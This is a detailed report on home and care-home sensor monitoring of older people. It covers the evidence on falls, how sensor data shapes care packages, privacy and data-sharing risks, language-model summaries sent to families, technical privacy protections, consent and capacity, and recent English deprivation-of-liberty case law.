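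The strength of evidence about falls depends heavily on who counted them and what they compared them with. In Social Care Today's *Interview reducing falls in care homes with Earzz acoustic monitoring* (2024), the supplier describes a Norfolk home where falls went from 13 to two over five weeks. The supplier picked this home afterwards, from several case studies, which makes luck a more plausible explanation. Luck alone would rarely produce a drop that large in a home picked in advance. A single resident who falls repeatedly can also account for most of a home's falls, so the total drops if that person goes into hospital.

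Local NHS bodies and councils have run larger pilots, usually comparing the months before installation with the months after:

- In Dorset, falls dropped by 49.2 per cent across six homes, according to BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction*. The pilot was part of a government programme to digitise social care. The supplier, Ally Cares, acknowledges that total falls rose at one site.
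- In Surrey, the local NHS system's own digital team ran the pilot with four care providers. NHS Surrey and Sussex ICB's *Falls prevention and detection technology cuts hospital admissions in half* reports 57 per cent fewer falls.
- In Suffolk, an NHS board compared six months before with six months after in 87 rooms. The result in THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI-enabled lighting with fewer falls-related hospital admissions* is "up to 75%" fewer hospital visits after falls, which gives the top of the range and leaves out the average.

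A before-and-after comparison attributes to the technology the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* shows how large those effects can be. Seven care homes each tried one of four systems in 2024, and ambulance call-outs for falls went down. But ambulance records for 183 care homes in the county, going back to April 2021, showed that call-outs had been declining since before the pilot, partly because the ambulance service was dealing with more incidents by telephone. The pilot homes followed the same trend, and the evaluators judged that any direct effect was "at best modest".

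The largest of these studies, *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. It covered 800 ceiling lamps that use AI to detect falls. The lamps first ran in a "learning mode", recording falls without alerting staff, and then in an active mode with alerts. Falls decreased from 1.85 per resident per month to 1.28, and the average staff response time dropped from 11 minutes to about three. The same lamps counted falls in both periods, so the result does not depend on how carefully staff filled in forms.

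The quicker response is the more convincing result, since an alert leads to it directly. For falls to drop, staff must also work out why someone fell and change the room or the routine. The drop in falls is also open to the before-and-after problem, because learning mode always came first. Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on fall detectors. Most of those studies found no reduction in falls or injuries, but did find fewer ambulance calls and less time on the floor.

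They also report 23 per cent fewer ambulance call-outs and estimate a net saving of between £8,601 and £26,096 per home per year. However, the scheme had chosen homes with a relatively high number of call-outs in the previous 12 months, and homes chosen this way tend to have fewer the next year even without new equipment. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* states that the local NHS board funded the lamps and commissioned the university's evaluation. Board staff were among the authors, and the manufacturer supplied the lamp data. None of this makes the findings wrong, but the board had bought 800 lamps and so had some interest in a favourable result.

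### How sensor data changes a care package

Sensor data can also affect how much care a person gets. In the DECIDE evaluation, practitioners compared what the person, the family and the paid carers said about daily life with what the sensors recorded. The practitioners then proposed the care package themselves, whereas some funding algorithms calculate one from a questionnaire. In one case they reduced help with meals because the data suggested that the person could prepare food if someone prompted them earlier in the day. In another, a care company in Riverbourne asked for a larger package for someone who it said regularly stayed up until 2 am. The sensors showed the person in bed at 11 pm and still there in the morning.

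The data can also support a larger care package. In Eastvale, the panel that approves expensive care wants evidence that a person's situation has changed, and one practitioner said it would feel "very insecure" to go before it without sensor data. Steventon and colleagues had similarly raised the possibility that telecare might uncover unmet needs and so increase the use of services.

The argument for using the data this way is that other evidence is often poor. One of Glasby and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that someone may tell an assessor they eat regularly because they have forgotten, or because they think it is the right answer. Care companies earn money from visits, so they have an interest in how many a person receives. Sensor records can also protect care that a person is already supposed to receive. A relative in Eastvale used them to complain that carers were spending too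 little time in the kitchen, and a practitioner in Riverbourne checked carers' logs against them, which left some home care staff uneasy about their own privacy. A smaller care package is not always a loss, since some people would rather make their own breakfast than have a stranger come in to do it.

Sensor data that shows no problems can have more than one explanation. Suppose a carer helps Mrs Ellis to bed at nine each evening and the sensors then show calm nights. Perhaps she no longer needs the visit, or perhaps the nights are calm because of it. The data can't show which is true, and the only direct test is to stop the visit, which would put her at risk. The sensors also record that she reached the bathroom, but not whether she held on to the wall all the way there. Some of the readings will be wrong as well.

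A council often both reads the data and pays for the care, so if it needs to save money, it will find the cheaper explanation easier to accept. Saving money was an open aim at the sites that Glasby and colleagues studied. One interviewee wanted to "make our money go further" and recalled politicians who believed technology "would save millions". When designing the study, the researchers consulted people who use care services. These people feared that the software's analysis would drive their care and leave them less choice, and they worried about seeing less of their care workers. For someone like the lonely mother in Eastvale, a visit to make lunch may provide the only conversation of the day, and a kitchen sensor would not record the loss of that conversation as a need.

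One family in Riverbourne felt that something like this had happened to them. A practitioner had been concerned about their grandmother's wandering, but the sensor data made it look less serious, and the family said that social care staff "prioritized the data over other things". This is only the family's account of one case, and the DECIDE evaluation does not show that a savings target changed anyone's care package. Many of the practitioners it quotes were wary of relying too heavily on the data. One said that the data only gives you a start and that you still have to find out what is going on.

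The obvious check would be to count how many care packages councils raised, cut or left alone after looking at sensor data. The evaluation gives examples in both directions but no such count, and its literature review found that most evidence of impact was individual cases and unverified projections of savings. RAND also says that the available data are too limited to assess the effect on care packages. Eastvale could probably start this count, because it already records the date of each change in a person's care and a coded reason for it. It would also need to compare these people with similar people whose packages it reviewed without sensors, and to record how everyone was doing a few months later.

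## What does sensor data reveal about a person, and who gets to see it?

A council that checks the sensors to decide whether Mrs Ellis needs help at night can also see when she goes to bed, when somebody visits and which nights she spends away.

### What people can infer from ordinary readings

Camden Council's *Lilli Assistive Technology*, the impact assessment for a London pilot with 50 licences, lists what the devices in each home transmit: door openings, movement, temperature, light levels and power use. None of this looks like medical information, but *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes earlier research that identified cooking times, mealtimes and night-time bathroom visits from sensor readings and used them to predict decline in older people's ability to manage daily life.

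These invented examples show how a relative, an operator or a piece of software might interpret such data, and how each interpretation could be wrong:

| What the sensors record | A likely inference | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in the bedroom at 4 am, night after night | Poor sleep | The dog |
| More bathroom visits than usual | Illness | A new water tablet |
| The front door opens, then movement in two rooms at once | A visitor | A pet, or a faulty sensor |
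| The sideboard with the sherry in it opens every evening | Drinking | She keeps her tablets there too |
| The visitor stays overnight, and the bed mat records a raised heart rate | Sex | A guest in the spare room and a bad dream |
| No movement or power use for two days | Absence from home | A failed hub |

Researchers have done a lot of work on detecting illness and disturbed sleep from sensor data. Software could plausibly also infer when someone has been drinking or having sex, though it might do this badly. A wrong guess about either could embarrass the person as much as a right one.

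Microphones pick up more. Romi Gubes, who runs the American-Israeli company Sensi.AI, told Globes in *Sensi.AI* that its system can draw on groans, weeping, laughter, use of the bathroom "and also everything that is said". In *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026), the company claims to assess more than 100 signals in every resident's room, including signs of emotional distress and cognitive decline.

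Language models could widen the range of inferences further. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) used one to draw conclusions about people from their phones. Of these inferences, 8.5 per cent involved medical conditions and 2.6 per cent involved mental health conditions, with guesses at diagnoses, medicines and doctors' names. A phone holds richer data than a motion sensor, so these percentages do not apply to Mrs Ellis's flat. But a supplier that uses a language model no longer has to build a separate detector for each condition its software guesses at.

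### Why a system without cameras can still intrude

Some people are comfortable with sensors as long as they don't take pictures. Charles Vergos, a 92-year-old in Las Vegas, asked his niece whether the sensors she proposed had cameras, and accepted them when he learned that they did not. He told KFF Health News, in *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera*, that after a while "you don't even think about it".

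Others in the same article could not forget the sensors and felt watched even without a camera in the room. One woman stopped dozing in her recliner because the system flagged her stillness as a problem and alerted her family. Another older person hurried in the bathroom for fear that taking too long would set off an alert, and hurrying there raises the risk of a fall.

Motion sensors show less than a camera at any one moment, but people accept them in bathrooms and bedrooms, where most would refuse a camera, and the sensors then run for months. They can build up a record of someone's most private routines that no visitor could have put together. *PrivateHub* (2026), which generates artificial sensor data to protect real people, treats bathing and leaving home as the private activities in its smart-home data, and simple sensors can detect both.

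### Where the data goes

Some information can leak before it reaches anyone in the care service. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) examines what a casual attacker with ordinary equipment could learn from a home's encrypted wireless traffic. Encryption hides the content of a message but not that a device sent one. The researchers combined the timing of appliance activity with the movement of smartphones to infer sleep, work schedules and the presence of guests.

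The supplier is usually next to see the data, and there may be more than one. According to the London Borough of Sutton's *Access Assure, Technology Enabled Care*, the council is the data controller, which means it decides why and how to use the data. Medequip Connect processes the data for the council, and Access Group works under Medequip Connect as a sub-processor. Each company adds staff accounts and servers to secure. North Yorkshire Council's *Data breach affecting NRS Healthcare and Medequip* describes a nationwide cyber attack on two care suppliers.

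A supplier can also profit from the data without selling it. Gubes told Globes that if the information shows families that a person is in distress for many hours a day, "they will be willing to purchase a more extensive service package". The American home care franchise Home Halo (2026) offers its clients Sensi.AI's three audio devices for free and expects the devices to help families understand when someone needs more care. Some of those clients probably do need more care, but Sensi.AI, which interprets the sounds, has customers who earn money when it finds such a need. The council has the opposite incentive, to find that a smaller care package is enough.

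Researchers can work with a participant number, but a monitoring centre operator who has to ring Mrs Ellis needs her name, her telephone number, her daughter's number and the alert on one screen. A careless call to the wrong relative would disclose as much as a hacker could. Nottingham City Council's *Pro-Active Care remote monitoring hospital discharge* (2024) describes the council's hospital discharge scheme, which involves an alarm service, a care agency and a sensor supplier.

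The council may then use the data when it reviews a care package, as Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of Lilli Assistive Technology* states. Criminals also target councils to steal data. Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Cyber attack data update* (2026) reports that the council wrote to more than 100,000 households after an attack in November 2025, and that the following March it was still working out which sensitive records the criminals had copied.

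In south Wales, Rhondda Cynon Taf Council may share sensor data with health board staff who help decide the level of care. It also gives relatives access to activity and movement data. A doubtful inference can do more lasting harm in a medical record than on an alert screen. If a nurse writes "possible cognitive decline" after a fortnight of odd readings, the next doctor may read the note without knowing that the patient's son was staying at the time, which could explain the readings.

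The hardest users to foresee are those who receive the data later. Nottinghamshire County Council's *Home monitoring technology privacy notice* lists housing associations, the fire service and voluntary organisations among possible recipients, and includes research as a purpose. For care records in general, Lincolnshire County Council's *Adult care services privacy notice* lists the police and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Adult Social Care* notice includes fraud prevention agencies. These notices do not show that anyone sends sensor data, such as counts of bathroom visits, to the benefits department. But once a social worker copies a sensor finding into the case notes, it becomes part of the care record, which Kensington and Chelsea Council, for example, keeps for eight years after closing the case.

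The theft with the clearest physical danger happened in August 2022, when hackers got into systems belonging to Advanced, which supplies software to the NHS and care providers, through a customer account that lacked a second login check. They took information about 79,404 people, including how to enter the homes of 890 people receiving care. A burglar who also had sensor data from those homes would know when they were empty. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £3.07 million (ICO, *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack*, 2025).

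### People who never agreed

When Mrs Ellis's niece stays the night, the sensors in the bathroom, hall and kitchen record her too, and probably nobody has asked her. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice devices and older adults, notes that the data one person discloses can inadvertently reveal information about others.

The niece isn't anonymous even if the system can't tell people apart, because her visits go into her aunt's record and anyone who knows she was there can work out which were hers. The problem is greater for a partner, who is there every night. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* cites a survey of 46 studies on health monitoring in smart homes. Few of those studies reported how accurately they could detect more than one person, and no clinical study using sensors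 around the home had specifically validated those sensors in realistic shared households.

Care workers have a different complaint, because the home is also their workplace. Sensors already let managers check their visits, and a microphone may also pick up what they say. Some of this monitoring protects the person receiving care. Gubes founded Sensi.AI after toddlers were abused at her daughter's nursery, and a worker who mistreats someone should not be able to block monitoring that would reveal it. That argument supports looking for signs of abuse, but it is a much weaker reason to let managers time routine tasks such as making tea.

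### Contextual integrity and the daughter

In the original story, news of Mrs Ellis's bathroom visits reached an operator, her daughter and a nurse, and few people would call that a breach of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why. People share private information all the time, in settings such as medicine, friendship and work, and each setting has expectations about where the information may go next. A breach happens when information moves in a way that violates them.

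Under the theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or a legal duty to report. Changing just one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

Suppose Mrs Ellis accepted the bathroom sensor so that someone would notice if she fell ill. If the operator rings her daughter about five visits in a night, the call serves that purpose. Now suppose the daughter has the app and scrolls through the bathroom record every morning, back to last spring. The person, the information and the recipient are the same, but the terms have changed, because the daughter can look whenever she likes instead of being told only if something looks wrong. Before the sensors, she would have had to ask how the night went, and her mother could have said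 "fine". If the daughter then sends the graph to her brother to argue for a care home, the information also has a new recipient. And if Mrs Ellis accepted the sensor so that she could stay at home, her daughter is now using the information against that aim.

The morning check could still be acceptable under the theory. A new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old custom did, once everyone's interests have been weighed. If Mrs Ellis's dementia were so advanced that her "fine" meant nothing, a daily check might be the kindest way to care for her.

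Older people may also want to keep some information from their families. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten older Americans on low incomes with self-reported cognitive decline, each with an informal carer, three times over about three weeks. Half the pairs were friends or neighbours, and only one was a parent and an adult child. Some of the older people hid from their adult children how much care they received. Someone who does this may not feel threatened by a neighbour knowing about their bad nights, but would feel threatened by a daughter who could see them in an app.

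*Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a camera-free system whose founder built it after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. His worry is understandable, since her silence could have been dangerous. But it was her decision whom to tell, and a system like this would take that decision away. Contextual integrity helps identify this conflict but cannot settle it when a parent and child have different expectations and the technology is too new for any custom to have formed. In practice, the app's default settings may determine who finds out before any custom does.

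### What older people say

Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, reviewed 70 publications based on interviews, focus groups and observation. The technologies ranged from tablets to robots, and 29 of the studies involved sensors in the home. Confidentiality came up in 24 publications, all of which described technology as a threat to it. Surveillance came up in 19, of which 16 were mostly negative about it, two were mixed and one was positive.

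People objected strongly to cameras and microphones, but simpler devices also worried some of them. One participant, discussing motion, door and kitchen temperature sensors, feared that a burglar "could see my data accidentally and come along after I go out". Another compared monitoring to life in East Germany. In one study, people worried about relatives "knowing too much" and using the data against them. But a person who wore a wrist monitor said "I feel safe", and 19 publications reported only good effects on relationships, often because the technology helped people stay at home.

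These figures count publications in which a theme appeared, so they don't show what share of older people object. The search ended in March 2022, and the review excluded people with cognitive impairments, who make up much of the population that care services monitor. Fasoli and colleagues report that a companion review found privacy and relationships were less prominent concerns in that group. That may partly reflect the questions researchers asked them.

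Living at home with sensors can also be more private than living in residential care. Of the 23 publications reviewed in *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology* (Langmann, 2025), 18 discussed privacy, and several suggested that home offers more of it. The review also reports growing concern about pressure to accept tracking in exchange for independent living. This pressure makes it harder to tell whether someone who agrees to tracking is content with it or just has no better option.

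### When a language model writes the family's summary

In Sutton's system, a language model already summarises people's activity and behaviour. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such summaries affect a family. The researchers first showed summaries of one older person's days to 12 people with older relatives and to two older women. Most of the 12 wanted even more detail. Neither older woman found the summaries intrusive, and one called herself "an open book".

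The researchers doubted that sample summaries could bring out real privacy concerns, so they tried the system for three months with a healthy 81-year-old woman and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. She wore a smartwatch and had 33 sensors in her flat. Each morning she had about an hour to delete sentences from the summary before it went to her son. If she did nothing, it was still sent. Both read it on at least nine days out of ten. She deleted ten sentences in total, on three days.

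Before the trial, one participant was happy to share everything. Then she read in a model-written summary that she had "remained mostly sedentary" and done a little in the kitchen. She agreed that the facts were right but said the summary "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing". She walked her dog three times a day, but there were no sensors in the street, so the model wrote mostly about the kitchen, where there were many.

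The researchers told the model to mention trips through the front door and gave it the usual routine of the woman being monitored. This helped, but it also led the model to report an afternoon nap when she had been at the doctor's. On a day when she was ill, the summary described her as restful. Her son learned more from her message about her cough and fever than from the watch and the 33 sensors.

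They also disagreed about her heart rate. The son liked having unusual readings pointed out and was not alarmed by them. His mother worried that he would be, and did not see what he was supposed to do about them. She was bothered by the picture of her that the readings gave him. Li and colleagues relate this to a theory of privacy in which conflict can arise from different expectations about how someone will receive shared information, even when nobody has broken a confidence. Someone applying contextual integrity could easily miss this problem, because the information went to the person she had chosen, on terms she had accepted.

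One mother and son cannot show how common such tensions are. But the tensions arose even though the researchers had deliberately started with a family in which they expected few, and a researcher checked every summary for the first 80 days, which a council would struggle to do for hundreds of people. Because his mother could delete sentences, the son also realised that a summary with little detail might mean she had removed something, and that he would have no way of knowing. He didn't mind, but a more anxious son or daughter might.

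Sketches of a person's activities might reveal less than written descriptions. In *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze*, Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace (2026) plan to show AI-generated sketches of daily activities to pairs of older people and their adult children. Three or four times a day for ten days, participants will report what they are doing, see a matching sketch and say whether they would share it or want to receive one like it. The study has no results yet, and it will not test whether sensors could produce accurate sketches, because the sketches will be based on what participants report.

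### What technical protections can and cannot do

Designers can limit how much data anyone has to be trusted with. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends processing data on the device, keeping it briefly and storing summaries instead of raw recordings. *Personal Data Protection in Smart Home Activity Monitoring for Digital Health* (Bettini, Moradbeikie and Civitarese, 2025) describes building privacy into a system for older people's homes from the start. The drawbacks in this table follow from how each method works, and their size in real homes is mostly unknown.

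| Protection | Protects against | Leaves exposed | Likely cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local processing: a hub in the home analyses the readings and sends out only results | Theft of raw readings from the supplier | The alert, often the most sensitive part | Smaller models, and faults that are harder to spot remotely |
| Coarser data, such as nightly totals | Reconstruction of someone's day hour by hour | Anything that shows in the totals | Small or large, depending on the total |
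| Short retention | Later breaches and new uses | Copies in case notes and screenshots | Little for sudden changes, a lot for slow decline |
| Access by role | Curious staff and relatives | Misuse by authorised people, and stolen accounts | None in the score, but the reader may lack context |
| Federated learning: each home trains a shared model and sends back only changes to its weights | A central store of everyone's readings | Details that leak through the changes, and the alerts themselves | A shared model may suit unusual households badly |
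| Differential privacy: software adds random noise to results | Working out one person's data from published statistics or a trained model | The original readings, if someone stores them | Small for large groups, severe for one person |

Local processing is often only partial. In the trial with the mother and son, code on the researchers' side analysed the raw readings, but the commercial language model still received her heart rate and step statistics. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that runs in the home and can call on a larger one in the cloud. The small model disguises a real command by sending it with between two and 19 fake ones. With 19 fakes, an eavesdropper guessing at random would pick the real command one time in 20, though a clever one might do better.

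Making sensor data coarser can protect privacy with almost no effect on alerts. Mrs Ellis's alert needs only a nightly count, so discarding the exact times would leave her z-score at 3.75. One total for each 24 hours would be more private, but it could hide the change in her nights. If her daytime visits vary with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the total is √(0.8² + 2²), or about 2.15. The same three extra visits would then score only 3 / 2.15 ≈ 1.4, which is below the lowest threshold that Bijlani and colleagues tested, so nobody would ring her.

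Differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets differing only in the item to be protected, the probability of any given result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. To hide a single bathroom visit with ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 visits. This would raise the standard deviation of her nightly count from 0.8 to about 1.6. With the alert threshold at 3 standard deviations above her average, five visits would then trigger an alert only about 8 per cent of the time.

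The same method works well for a council that wants only the total number of visits across 1,000 homes. If the council caps each person's count at ten visits and hides each person's whole night, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 visits, which is less than 1 per cent of a total of roughly 2,000.

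## Can a person who depends on care freely agree to be monitored?

Mrs Ellis might not want a sensor in her bathroom even if the council deleted every timestamp from her data. Many people who depend on care, including some who have dementia, can freely decide whether to be monitored. They need someone to explain the system in words they can follow, and they need to know their care will continue if they say no. The second condition is much harder to meet, and a signed form can't show that a service has met it.

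Valid consent depends on information, capacity and freedom to refuse. Mrs Ellis needs to know that the device records when she uses the bathroom, that a stranger may ring her about it, which relatives can see the record, and that the council may use it when reviewing her care package. She doesn't need to know how infrared works. An installer could easily leave out the council's use of the record, which is the point most likely to change her answer. If the supplier later updates the software to estimate cognitive decline, her agreement to a sensor that helps to spot infections doesn't cover that.

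A person's capacity to consent can change after a sensor is installed. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans warn in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) that monitoring can turn from support into intrusive surveillance when a person with dementia cannot fully consent or "meaningfully withdraw". Withdrawing is harder with some devices than with others. Anyone who dislikes a smartwatch can stop wearing it, but to stop a wall sensor they may have to find the supplier's number and explain themselves to a call handler.

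Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the three to check. Suppose a social worker tells Mrs Ellis that without sensors she will probably have to move into a care home. This could be an honest account of the risk. People agree to surgery because the alternative is worse, and we still treat their consent as valid. But the council both tells Mrs Ellis what her alternative is and helps to decide it. If a carer could visit at night but the council would rather pay for a sensor, she faces a move because of the council's budget, not her health. Her agreement is then very weak evidence of whether she minds the monitoring.

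A person can feel pressured to accept monitoring without being threatened. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) tells staff to watch for fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden, any of which may stop people expressing what they want. This advice comes from guidance on when care arrangements amount to confinement, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). It applies equally to a mother whose daughter leaves work every time an alert comes in.

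### Agreeing to a sensor and agreeing to the use of data

Putting a device in someone's home and using the data it records need separate justifications. Consent normally covers installing the device. Using the data requires a lawful basis under data protection law, and consent is only one of several. A council may rely instead on "public task", which means it needs the data for an official function such as assessing someone's care needs. If the council relies on consent, the person being monitored can withdraw it and the council must stop using the data, but if it relies on public task, it may have grounds to keep using the readings it already holds.

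Agreeing to have a sensor installed is easy to confuse with consenting to the use of the data as its legal basis. A practitioner asks "Are you happy for us to put this in?", Mrs Ellis says yes, and she reasonably assumes that if she later says no, both the monitoring and the use of her data will stop. Public task can be a more honest legal basis, because asking for consent is misleading when the council would use the data whatever she said. But public task doesn't give anyone permission to put a sensor in her bathroom, so someone still has to ask her about that.

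*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence held in July and August 2026. Consent was the most prominent theme. Contributors doubted that it is always meaningful when people rely on services, are unsure what the AI is doing, or have less power than those asking for their consent. English councils were taking different approaches to consent and lawful basis, and wanted earlier national guidance, even if provisional. They also asked what a person must understand for consent to count, and when a public task would be a better lawful basis than explicit consent.

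The briefing draws on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with sector organisations and a "practice surgery" on 5 August attended by 54 people from councils and adult social care roles. DHSC funded the work. SCIE describes it as emerging intelligence, not formal research. The briefing names no councils or suppliers and doesn't give the number of people who held each view. It is decent evidence that practitioners are unsure of the rules, but it can't show how often people feel unable to refuse monitoring, and it lists no group that took part as people who receive care.

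Participants said that people may accept technology more readily later in their care than at an earlier, preventive stage. Perhaps people see more use for it by then. They may also have fewer alternatives, in which case a rising acceptance rate would be a poor measure of how content they are.

### When someone cannot make the decision

Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity means being able to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) sets out the test, which is materially the same in Northern Ireland. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, and communicate a decision. Someone who can't do this lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain.

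The Act presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. Someone who forgets the conversation later that day may still have had capacity during it, because she only has to remember the information long enough to decide. She may also be able to decide about one device and not another. A sensor that reports if the front door opens at night is much easier to understand than a system that compares her routine with a baseline and sends its inferences to people she has never met.

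If she cannot decide, whoever acts for her must act in her best interests, which include more than her safety. The Court of Protection, which settles disputes about people who lack capacity, summarises the rules in *Oxfordshire County Council v P* (2026). Decision-makers must consider the person's wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would influence her if she could decide, and the views of those who care for her. No factor automatically outranks the others, so her objection and her daughter's anxiety both carry weight, but neither always settles the matter.

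They must also ask whether they could achieve the same purpose as effectively with less restriction of her rights and freedom. If she might trip on the way to the bathroom, they should consider a lamp in the hall before a motion sensor, and a motion sensor well before a camera. The words "as effectively" leave plenty of room for argument, because a supplier can nearly always say that more data would work better. If about one alert in 14 is correct, recording her nights is less useful than advertised, and the service has a weaker case for overriding her dislike of the sensor.

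In the Oxfordshire case, the judge accepted that carers should strive for the less restrictive option, but the choice still had to be in the woman's best interests overall.

### Cameras that the family installs

A council has procedures for all this, at least on paper, but a son who installs a camera himself may have none. SCIE's contributors said practitioners may need clearer guidance on family-installed technology, and practical tools for weighing risk, autonomy, privacy and family concern. SCIE's questions for further work include what guidance to give when a family acts independently.

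For *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (2025), Tian, Dunn and colleagues interviewed 26 adults without siblings who lived in Europe and had at least one parent elsewhere, usually in China. Most took their parents' privacy and dignity seriously. A couple of them thought it justifiable to install monitoring against a parent's wishes if the parent became very dependent or was in imminent danger. One would consider hiding sensors from a mother with signs of dementia, to spare her pride, and telling her later at a good time.

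Another participant said that parents whose minds were clear "would definitely be against this matter". If the camera still seemed necessary, this participant would install it without telling them. The participant saw no need to negotiate with a parent who was lying in bed. In either case, the parent would be monitored without having agreed to it. In England, a relative has no general power to overrule an adult who has capacity, however worried the relative is. The interviews mostly covered what people might do, and the researchers did not interview the parents.

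An English court recently had to decide what to do with cameras already in place. *Considering 'deprivation of liberty' in a family home setting after AGNI* (Kitzinger, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 June about a woman in her twenties with a severe learning disability, who lives in an annex to her parents' home. She uses a wheelchair and has several epileptic seizures a day. Kitzinger observed by video link without access to the case documents, so the account depends on her notes of what people said.

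The woman's family had put cameras in the bathroom, above the bed and in the lounge. They installed the bathroom camera because of incidents with staff. She was never alone in that room, and neither the council nor the Official Solicitor, who represented her, thought the camera there was in her best interests. Her parents told the court that they had disconnected it.

The bed camera let a night carer watch her on a tablet from another room. The judge asked whether the alternative was for carers to sit in the bedroom staring at her, and the Official Solicitor accepted that the camera was less intrusive than that. This is a strong argument for the camera if she needed someone awake and watching her all night, but there was some doubt at the hearing about whether she did. If she didn't, the camera should be compared with letting her sleep unwatched.

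The lounge camera was the most disputed. According to the Official Solicitor, the family first said it was there to keep her safe and investigate things like unexplained bruises. Later they said it was for training staff and sharing videos with clinicians, since her seizures can be very hard to spot. The case manager at first thought the cameras were not the least restrictive option, but changed her mind as she got to know the woman. The judge found all the cameras still in use "reasonable and necessary" under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. He also thought it useful to keep the recordings because clinicians might learn from them what triggers the seizures.

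I think the medical reason is the best one for the lounge camera, but it would justify the camera only while clinicians are learning something from the footage. After two years of proceedings, there was still no overall written care plan, which would be the obvious place to set a date for checking whether they still are.

### When monitoring becomes part of a deprivation of liberty

Some care arrangements confine a person so much that the law treats them as a deprivation of liberty. Article 5 of the Convention then requires a legal procedure and a right to challenge the deprivation in court. In English hospitals and care homes, the procedure is the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. In other settings, including people's own homes, a court must authorise the deprivation.

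On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, the 2014 case that had set the test for whether a person was deprived of her liberty. Under that test, courts asked whether she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. If she lacked capacity to decide about her living arrangements, she could not validly consent to them, even if she seemed happy. Courts must now look at the person's whole situation, and no single factor is decisive. The factors include the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff apply them, and how normal the setting is.

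The court also distinguished this kind of consent from mental capacity. Someone who lacks capacity under the 2005 Act can still give "valid consent" if she is aware of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer that she has consented. This rule concerns only confinement, so a person who seems happy with her carers has not thereby agreed to let a supplier analyse her sleep.

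Article 5 protects physical liberty, so watching someone does not on its own deprive her of it. A motion sensor that only counts bathroom visits doesn't restrict where Mrs Ellis can go. A sensor on the front door does if it brings a carer who leads her back inside. The Supreme Court judges listed electronic monitoring, along with sedatives and physical restraint, among measures that could be overused, misused or abused, even in a person's own home (paragraph 54 of the judgment, reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*).

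Three early cases show how judges have applied the test:

| Case | Restrictions, including monitoring | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in the family annex | Care day and night, cameras above the bed and in the lounge, unable to leave without help | Not deprived of her liberty |
| Woman in supported living in Oxfordshire | Locked external doors, sensors on the front door and bedroom doors, window restrictors, one-to-one support on every outing | Very likely confined, with too much doubt to infer consent |
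| AR | Waking one-to-one support for 24 hours a day, locked doors and garden gate, window restrictors, physical intervention | Not confined |

On paper, AR lived under heavier restrictions than the woman in Oxfordshire, who had 35 hours of one-to-one support a week and nobody awake for her at night. Cornerstone Barristers' *One of the first reported judgments* (2026) reports that AR's circumstances were found not to be an objective confinement. A summary of *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* lists objection and consent among the factors that matter "profoundly", along with a protective purpose and relative normality. The woman in Oxfordshire had said at various times that she wanted to live with her grandmother, her parents or her advocate. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports the barrister Alex Ruck Keene's warning that the Oxfordshire decision depended on its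 particular facts and is not a precedent for how to read the new test, so it does not show that door sensors push a case towards either outcome.

The reasoning in the annex case is the most troubling of the three. The Official Solicitor argued, in effect, that the woman was so disabled that she had no liberty to lose. The judge found this "deeply philosophically difficult" but concluded that the Supreme Court's ruling required him to find no deprivation. Her parents also argued that she was not deprived of her liberty, but for a kinder reason. They said that she was cared for, not confined, and that she could show she was happy. The judge provisionally thought that she could not meaningfully agree to her circumstances.

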